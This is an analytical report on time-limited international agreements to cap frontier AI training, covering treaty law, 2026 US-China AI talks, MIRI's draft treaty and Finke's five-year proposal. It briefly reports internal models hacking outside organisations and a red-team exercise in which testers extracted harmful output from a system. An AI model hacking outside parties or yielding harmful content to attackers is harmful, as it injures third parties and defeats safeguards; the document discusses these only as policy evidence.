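# Time-limited agreements between some states on frontier AI: expiry, renewal and the treatment of non-parties

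## What these agreements are, and the treaty law they rest on

In a time-limited agreement on frontier AI, a group of states accept limits on the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day for a set number of years. The agreement may limit how much computation a developer can use to train one model, or how soon a developer can release a finished model to the public. It is plurilateral if it has more than two member states and they do not aim to include every state from the start. No such agreement is in force today. The material available so far consists of drafts, a recently begun dialogue between the United States and China, and the experience of older treaties on microchips, missiles, fish and the ozone layer.

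A hypothetical agreement illustrates most of the terms. Eight states agree that for three years no developer on their territory will train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total over a training run measures the run's size, so this limit is called a compute cap. The eight states are the parties, and every other state is a non-party. A ninth state that joins in the second year does so by accession. The three-year limit is a sunset clause, which ends an agreement, or one duty in it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. The renewal rule determines what happens if nobody acts by that date. Under opt-in renewal the cap lapses unless the parties act to extend it, while under automatic renewal it continues unless one of them objects.

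A party that wants to leave early gives withdrawal notice, say six months, and the cap still applies to its developers during that period. The text may contain a relaxation condition, for instance that the cap rises tenfold once the parties' testing bodies agree on a reliable way to detect a dangerous capability. If the other seven had lifted trade penalties on one state when it joined, a snapback procedure would restore those penalties after a complaint unless there was a decision to keep them lifted.

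A cap in FLOP also loosens over time, even if nobody cheats, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more capability from each operation. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for that improvement. If efficiency doubles every $d$ months, a run of $C$ FLOP that starts $t$ months into the agreement is equivalent to a run of $C \times 2^{t/d}$ FLOP on signing day. With a hypothetical doubling time of twelve months, a run exactly at the cap at the end of the third year is equivalent to a signing-day run of eight times the cap. With a hypothetical doubling time of six months, the multiple is 64. A cap on new training also does not restrict open-weight models already in circulation, which anyone can copy and run because their developers have published the trained parameters.

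The events of 2026 give a rough sense of how long three years is in this field. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown vulnerabilities in software, and withheld the model from the public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). These events took about four months, a ninth of the example's three-year term. President Trump put the American lead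 over China at a year to a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has an interest in the number, but if it is roughly right, a three-year term is at least twice as long as that lead.

### Outsiders, exits and endings in treaty law

The background rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they joined the Convention. Many of its rules on ending a treaty are defaults, and matter most where negotiators left something out.

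Articles 34 to 36 deal with "third states", the Convention's term for non-parties. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. An obligation arises under article 35 only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. For a right, article 36 presumes the third state's assent until there is some sign to the contrary. The eight states could therefore give every other country a right to see their safety test results without those countries having to do anything, but they could not put a ninth country's developers under the cap without that country's written acceptance.

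Article 34 protects outsiders only from legal duties, and most of the ways a treaty can hurt them don't involve imposing duties. If the eight states stop selling advanced chips to countries that stay out, those countries are harmed even though the treaty places no obligation on them. Their objection would have to rest on some other body of law, such as a trade agreement.

Article 54 allows a party to leave a treaty either as the treaty itself provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Article 56 covers treaties that provide for neither termination nor withdrawal. A party to such a treaty may leave on its own only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

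A treaty with a fixed term can be harder to leave during that term than one with no end date. A three-year clause is itself a provision on termination, so article 56 does not apply, and a state cannot use it to argue for an implied right to withdraw. If the eight states set a three-year term but include no withdrawal clause, each is bound for the full three years unless the other seven agree to let it leave.

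Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, probably would not give a party a way out of the agreement if AI took an unexpected turn. A party can invoke it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A party cannot invoke it if its own breach caused the change. Governments that sign a cap on AI training do so because they expect the technology to change fast, so they would have difficulty arguing later that fast change was unforeseen. A particular development, such as a cheap training method that made FLOP irrelevant, might still qualify, but a government would be unwise to count on it. If the parties want the limits to change with events, they have to write the conditions for relaxing them into the agreement.

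Under Article 70, when the treaty ends, the parties no longer have to perform it, but rights, obligations and legal situations already created through its execution remain. Suppose that a developer in one of the eight states trains a model above the cap in the second year, in breach of that state's duty. Once the cap expires at the start of the fourth year, nothing in the expired treaty stops the developer from selling the model, but the other parties keep their claims over the breach. Inspection data is a harder case, because a promise to keep another country's technical secrets must be performed year after year and would by default end with the other duties. Article 70 allows the treaty to provide otherwise, so a careful drafter would state that the duty of confidentiality continues after the cap expires.

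All of this assumes a treaty, and much of what governments announce about AI is something else. Under article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The test is whether the states meant to take on legal obligations, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty and an "accord" may not be one. A political declaration can set out the same cap in nearly the same words. A government that breaks it damages its reputation, and other governments may retaliate in ways that were already open to them, but they gain no legal claim. A government can also drop the commitment without giving notice. Declarations appeal to governments because they are quick, since they need no ratification and leaders can issue one at the end of a summit.

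MacCarthy and Schonander describe a clear example. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy itself, which each side held for its own reasons and would presumably have kept if the other had refused.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

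No agreement between states that is now in force limits the size of a training run or the date of a model's release. The closest thing is the talks on AI between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later that they had agreed to hold the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

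During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and said they would resume by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also extended their trade truce by two months.

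In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session and said preparations were taking place within the two countries' trade consultations. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

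Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This account rests on Bessent's remarks, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. In the Chinese foreign ministry's version, the two countries guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but there is no mention of any limit on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted this difference.

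The Shenzhen understanding does not meet the definition in article 2 because it is not in writing. International law recognises some oral agreements, so that alone is not quite decisive. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is best treated as a political declaration with little substance. It also does not address the size of the models anyone trains.

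Trump's position is unclear. At the APEC meeting he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted by VOA. On 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The two statements are consistent if he objects to rules that many countries write but not to rules that he writes with Xi. He said "the two of us" would set up the guardrails. If that reading is right, a bilateral deal that others join later has better prospects under this president than a group of eight. He had also said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and he has not withdrawn that statement since.

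### Who wants what

The demand for a way to slow AI development comes largely from inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

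The signatories want to be able to slow AI development if needed, but they did not call for a pause. They left the mechanism undefined, which probably helped attract so many signatures. Their published comments differ, and not all of them can be counted as supporters of a treaty. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

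Amodei has gone further than the statement. He has asked for an extra year or two, roughly the time a fixed-term agreement could provide. He also proposes an independent evaluator inside each company with continuing access to training, the China analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The proposal includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao says, but China's rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing place in a laboratory during training. An agreement that relied on such evaluators would therefore require something new of both countries.

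Bessent said in September that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, takes this to suggest that Chinese cooperation might change American policy, though it concedes the remark could also mean that nothing would. It urged the two governments to open an emergency line, to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI as distinct from commercial rivalry, and to set up a working group on pacing. They have since agreed on the line but have announced no shared definition. The definition would matter more for any agreement that includes limits, because conditions for relaxing restrictions or triggering new ones would depend on it.

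MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and compare notes on testing and mitigation, without bargaining or aiming for a binding treaty or shared norms. The two governments would act in parallel, each for its own reasons, and neither would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. The talks would exclude export controls and any pressure on China to give up open-weight models, because Beijing would see that pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. The two sides might discuss release restrictions after a long period of building confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander are arguing partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to produce agreements that constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, America's.

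Their main evidence is a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to trade grievances. This is a good argument for sending delegations with matching expertise. It is weaker evidence about whether a negotiation over limits would fail, since nobody in Geneva was negotiating limits.

The deeper disagreement is over whether a country would choose restraint alone. Parallel action works for measures that each government wants anyway, like keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons. "Pacing the Frontier" starts from the premise that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. If that is right, exchanging best practices will improve the tests but won't slow development, and only a promise that depends on the other side's promise can do that. Supporters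 of the Brookings position could reply that such a promise is worth little between governments that trust each other so little, which is a fair point given the record of 2026. That objection applies as much to how the parties would check compliance as to whether they should agree.

Some people also want a universal institution under the United Nations and regard any deal among a few states as the wrong starting point, because the countries outside would live with rules they had no part in writing. Article 34 does not meet that complaint, for the reason given above. Governments, however, are building a different kind of institution. China has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged Washington and Beijing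 to talk about the technology's future, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report.

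## Draft AI treaties without an end date

One of the fullest drafts of an agreement to limit frontier AI has no end date. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, the draft sets its limits below the level Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous. It presumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is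 trying to build superintelligence.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a treaty cap before MIRI's draft did, and included an emergency hotline and review conferences. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles with numbers, precedents and commentary, enough detail to work out who could loosen the limits, how a country would leave, and what would happen to countries that never joined.

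Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their draft treaty soon. They sketch a path that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiated limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would be an early step.

### Limits that two governments can change

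The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. A run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either country's inspectors can refuse it, even if the developer is in a third country. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training above $10^{23}$ FLOP on models trained before the agreement, many of which are open-weight.

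These limits are far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025. They chose a low cap partly to allow for better algorithms. To make the cap enforceable, the draft moves every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could break the rules only very slowly.

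Better algorithms would loosen this cap over time, as they would any cap in FLOP. The paper relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the $10^{24}$ cap would be as capable after three years as a run of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at signing, and after ten years as one of about $6 \times 10^{28}$. To slow these gains, the draft restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Since the restrictions may not work completely, it also allows changes to the thresholds without a new treaty.

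An Executive Council has the final say over those changes and acts only by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, describes the United States and China as its only members "initially and perhaps ultimately". A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tests models, proposes new thresholds and can authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluation or medicine. Either Council member can veto its decisions. When delay would be dangerous, the technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately. Although the treaty itself has unlimited duration, such an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

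If the United States and China disagree, the existing thresholds stay. Scher and colleagues present this consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does provide that protection, because one government can block any loosening, but it also lets one government block any tightening. If the research restrictions had no effect, the effective compute allowed under an unchanged cap would grow about 240-fold during a five-year deadlock.

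Other parties have little say. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, though that interval may need to be shortened. But amendments need only the Council's consensus to take effect, and the conference cannot end or renew the treaty. A country that joined would be accepting in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed on.

### How a party would leave

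Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty makes its duration unlimited. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, while the convention requires 90 days.

During those months the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, along with its advanced chip-making equipment, out of the country to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it is a non-party, and the coalition may still act against it if it starts work on superintelligence.

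Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in older treaties. They want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could set off others. The timing is sensible as drafting, because the state gives up its hardware while it is still a party, so the duty doesn't have to survive its exit. Enforcement is the weak point, because a government that wants to leave in order to race for superintelligence has the strongest reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger mechanisms but leave them out of the text, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence.

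An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its withdrawal article also provides for unlimited duration, twelve months' notice and the removal of chips. The main difference is that a central international agency, the ISIA, oversees the removal and approves the destination, whereas the paper gives those tasks to the technical body and the Council. MIRI's team says the revision moves from a highly centralised authority to a body that helps the United States and China coordinate while they do most of the verification themselves. The team also replaced "treaty" with "agreement", a change it called mostly rhetorical. The label would make no legal difference under article 2 of the Vienna Convention.

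The change of supervisor matters most if the United States or China leaves. Article XV has no special rule for Council members, and the Council acts by consensus, so a literal reading would let a departing China veto any location the United States proposed for China's chips. An independent agency could at least have made the decision without China, although it might not have been able to enforce it.

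These may simply be gaps in a first attempt. The website version states that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and a member of MIRI's team has since expressed little confidence in the withdrawal terms.

### When development could resume

MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a multi-year record of solving its problems. They would also want an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

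All of this appears in the paper's explanatory chapters and not in the treaty's fifteen articles. The conditions are therefore not legal conditions for relaxing the limits, and no party could demand looser limits by showing that they had been met. At least one other proposal, for a five-year agreement, writes its conditions into the text.

The paper argues against an end date because it is uncertain how hard alignment is. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, it says, but might also be too short, and governments would probably need years for the other problems even if alignment turned out to be easy. It therefore favors preparing for a long halt that leaders can shorten over planning a short one and finding the work unfinished. The paper also considers the objection that a short pause would be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. It replies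 that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy.

This uncertainty doesn't settle whether to set an end date. Governments can end a long agreement early or extend a short one, but only if they agree to. Otherwise, the treaty's terms determine what happens. MIRI's choice makes sense if resuming AI development too early is much worse than resuming too late. A government that expected great benefits from AI, or feared being locked into a rival's preferred limits, could weigh the two errors differently.

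In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic agreed that the world might need a halt of decades but rejected the claim that it definitely does. The critic also objected that the draft has no good exit plan, because the research ban would slow the safety work needed to end the halt. The critic favours letting capabilities rise slowly under supervision, so that researchers can study stronger models and use them as assistants. A defender replied that the draft provides an exit through its governing body, which can approve credible safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough) when researchers produce them. The defender thought that anything more specific would be guesswork today and that the decision should go to people who will know more. The critic answered that once the body began approving development, the result would be much the same as supervised scaling.

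The defender is right that the draft contains a procedure, and the technical body's power to authorise larger runs for safety work supports the point. But the draft sets no standard for that body to apply. Suppose that in the eighth year an American company produces a safety case that convinces the United States but not China. The limits would stay in place. China might be refusing because it doubts the evidence, or because it is behind and gains from the delay, and the draft provides no way to tell which. The United States could then accept the refusal, bargain, or withdraw and lose its chips.

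The critic's other worry was that the agreement would collapse before anyone had used the time well. The critic reported that war games of similar arrangements had often ended in breakdown. If the chance of collapse were 5 per cent each year, an agreement would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. Scher and colleagues partly agree, conceding that leaders may one day have to compare the danger of a secret project elsewhere with the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

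### What the draft does to countries outside

The planned length of the halt helps explain why the draft treats non-parties so severely. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On those figures, an agreement lasting two or three years might not need to restrict most other countries, but one that may last for decades does.

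Article I lets only parties use the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence, and only under supervision. Article VI applies this to trade by presuming approval for AI chip sales between parties and refusal for exports of AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. Even a party needs the Council's consensus to buy chip-making equipment, because it could build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

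The rules also restrict advanced chips other than AI hardware, which a party may sell to a non-party only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. "Advanced" includes any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, such as the main processors of most current phones and laptops. The draft does not presume refusal for these sales, but a non-party would still depend on the coalition's permission for fairly ordinary electronics.

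Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, and use existing AI models over the internet. The coalition could cut off both if it needed to. MIRI's follow-up post about countries that stay out adds import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for their AI industries. Researchers who moved to those countries to continue banned work would risk arrest. The chips already there would wear out or become obsolete, and the coalition would not replace them.

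The stated purpose is to make joining attractive. A member can own chips, make them and run existing models without provoking a hostile response. MIRI's post adds other inducements, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. MIRI also argues that outsiders are a burden even if they never try to build superintelligence, because the parties have to pay to monitor them and the outsiders' companies can undercut firms that bear the costs of compliance. But for a country that already has many chips, much of the reward for joining is keeping what it has.

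A government can be treated like a party to an agreement without joining it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its political status would complicate any agreement that includes China. Scher and colleagues would address this by copying an existing arrangement on nuclear energy. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

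If denying hardware does not work, Article XII authorises "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence or about to start, inside or outside the coalition. Except in emergencies, the parties must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage computer systems, seize chips or destroy AI facilities by military force. A state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or pursue regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

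The draft spells this out, where most agreements leave it implicit, on the reasoning that explicit threats deter better and explicit rules make misuse harder. The legal basis for attacking a non-party is weak. A country that never joined has not promised to tolerate an attack, and under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the parties can't make that promise for it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack and would have to be read very broadly to cover a training run.

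### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China from the start. On the forum LessWrong, the user eva b presented a paper that proposes a binding agreement among middle powers, meaning countries that can neither compete seriously for superintelligence nor make a superpower stop. The paper warns that such countries may otherwise have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that the winner respects their sovereignty.

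The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign to show one another that they were willing, without yet taking on much of a burden or provoking anyone. The population condition would make it hard for rich countries to start alone. The European Union, for example, has a large share of world output but only about a twentieth of the world's people.

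Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would impose wider trade bans only as penalties. The treaty would define specific steps in AI research as red lines and set a response to each. The responses would escalate from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that the target could not single out one country for retaliation. Members would claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research, as they would against an armed attack. The arrangement is meant to make staying out more damaging as the coalition grows, until either superpower could seriously harm the other by joining.

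GDP may be a poor measure of that leverage. According to MIRI's account of the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms are among the few large suppliers of the memory. A coalition with 20 per cent of world GDP could do far more damage if it included the Netherlands and South Korea.

In eva b's summary, the agreement has a starting condition but no term, review date or withdrawal clause. It would work alongside separate verification rules, such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which do not include MIRI's articles on review and withdrawal. If the final text also lacked these provisions, article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply by default, and a member that wanted to leave would have to argue that it had an implied right to do so. The summary also does not explain what happens if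 members leave and the coalition drops below 20 per cent.

One reader of the proposal objected that the United States could pressure members separately and make early defection attractive to each, even if the coalition shares the burden of retaliation. A defender of the proposal called this a good point and said there had been no time to address it in the first version. The defender suggested very heavy penalties for defecting as one possible remedy, and also argued that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that superintelligence would, at best, leave its state absorbed into an order run by Washington.

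Such conviction would have to spread through many governments and survive their elections. Heavy penalties for defectors would help hold the coalition together once it formed, but they would also make governments more reluctant to sign, and the agreement has no force until enough of them do. The reader also doubted that economic penalties would stop a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years, because it would accept enormous economic losses to get there. The defender answered that the right of self-defence exists for that case, and that economic penalties might at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers strengthened their military deterrence.

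## A five-year AI agreement with set conditions for relaxing it

MIRI's draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues left their conditions for lifting the halt out of its articles. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties have accepted conditions for loosening it by then. The parties would set up an organisation to propose these conditions after signing, name the dangers the conditions must address, and set a deadline for accepting them.

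Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, wrote the paper for a workshop on AI governance in Seoul. Its main restriction, a compute cap, comes from Scher and colleagues. The paper focuses on how the restriction should end, which Finke thinks earlier proposals neglected.

### Who signs, and why they would comply

Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign, and that a few countries with a much smaller but not negligible ability to build frontier AI stay out. In practice, the parties would probably press every capable country to join. Finke plans for the worse case to show that the design can work even if some do not join.

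Finke's assumption about enforcement is also pessimistic. Some proposals would have governments hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key, but Finke assumes no such system exists. Without one, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Those reputations are worth more if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and Finke isn't sure that they will.

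The paper is more optimistic about what governments believe. It assumes that the parties take the danger from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially. Nothing Washington has said in 2026 suggests that it takes the danger that seriously. Finke argues that governments willing to negotiate such a limit probably would. That is reasonable, but it means the agreement is designed for governments that have already changed their minds. Finke also cites the research group Epoch AI to put the United States about seven months ahead of China, well short of the year to a year and a half that Trump has claimed.

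### Four criteria and seven kinds of condition

Finke pictures the agreement loosening in steps, with the cap rising each time the parties meet a relaxation condition. A high enough cap would amount to no agreement at all. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the parties have actually dealt with the risks. It has to hold up when companies spend heavily on satisfying the wording, and when somebody else wants to keep the limits after they have stopped being useful.
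- **Verifiability** is whether all parties can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition has come true. It tends to conflict with accuracy, because progress in research or in a society's resilience is hard to measure.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. A government without one is more likely to cheat.
- **Precedent** is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

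Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates seven kinds of condition as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
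| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deferring the conditions to a later body | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgement, made without a scoring scale or a panel of raters. The discussion calls precedent "low" for an agreement without a relaxation condition, but the table rates it medium. The ratings are useful as a checklist of what negotiators would argue about, but I wouldn't put weight on the difference between a medium and a high.

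An agreement with no relaxation condition suits people who think nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. By default, its parties could end it only by unanimous consent. Finke suggests that article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, might release them if a non-party came close to building more advanced AI than theirs. That seems doubtful, since the article covers only unforeseen changes and a rival catching up is among the first things the parties would foresee.

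### Time limits and the build-up before expiry

With a fixed time limit, the parties meet at the end of the term and vote on an extension. The end date is clear to everyone, many treaties have used such limits, and the limit can serve as a stopgap while the parties work on something better.

Its weakness is accuracy, which Finke rates low. Finke warns that developers who are confident the parties won't renew can spend the last part of the term preparing to expand. The date also lets lobbyists focus on a single decision. By Finke's figures, discussed below, a large data centre takes roughly four to twelve months to build, so a company expecting the cap to lapse after month 60 would probably start building between months 48 and 56.

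Some of the build-up would happen without any such plan. Finke expects companies to remain free to run models at least as powerful as today's. They would therefore keep buying chips to serve their customers, and could switch those chips to training on the day the cap ended. Finke says the parties might have to extend the restrictions to cover preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The final recommendation includes no such rule. MIRI's draft would put every large cluster in a monitored facility, so the parties could at least see the build-up coming.

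### Asking experts, counting incidents, building together

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean safety research together with society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and economic upheaval. Progress in preparedness is the only kind of condition that Finke rates high on accuracy. One way to judge this progress is to appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the cap only with its approval.

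Deciding what to ask the council is the hard part. Finke considers asking for the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. As printed, the rule would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place, but Finke presumably meant the opposite. Even with the rule corrected, a government could respect the experts and still reject their answer, because it worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI or was willing to run more risk. Finke counts this as a loss of sovereignty that would discourage some governments from signing.

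The council could instead check off a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The most demanding candidate is to prove that a system cannot produce harmful output, or to bound mathematically how often it will, which many developers treat as intractable. Another is to build a capable system whose outputs researchers can explain completely from the concepts in its internal computation, though they have no agreed measure of when an explanation is complete.

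A more practical candidate is that a capable system withstands determined attempts to extract harmful content. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system. They got harmful output in many cases, but no tester got it on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The condition Finke sketches, no harmful output at all, would not have been met in either round. A looser condition, that nobody succeeds on all ten cases, would have been met in the first round but not the second. Negotiators would therefore have to agree in advance on the number of testers, the time allowed and the pass mark. Finke doesn't recommend any condition from this group and thinks none would be enough alone.

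Counting incidents looks like a simpler condition. Existing AI would remain in use under the cap, so several years with little harm might suggest that the world could handle a higher cap. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate a condition of zero incidents is unrealistic, and the parties would need to agree on how much damage counts. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke's main objection is that good behaviour by restricted systems is weak evidence of how unrestricted ones would behave. That objection makes the medium rating for accuracy look generous. The high rating for verifiability also looks generous, since Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer.

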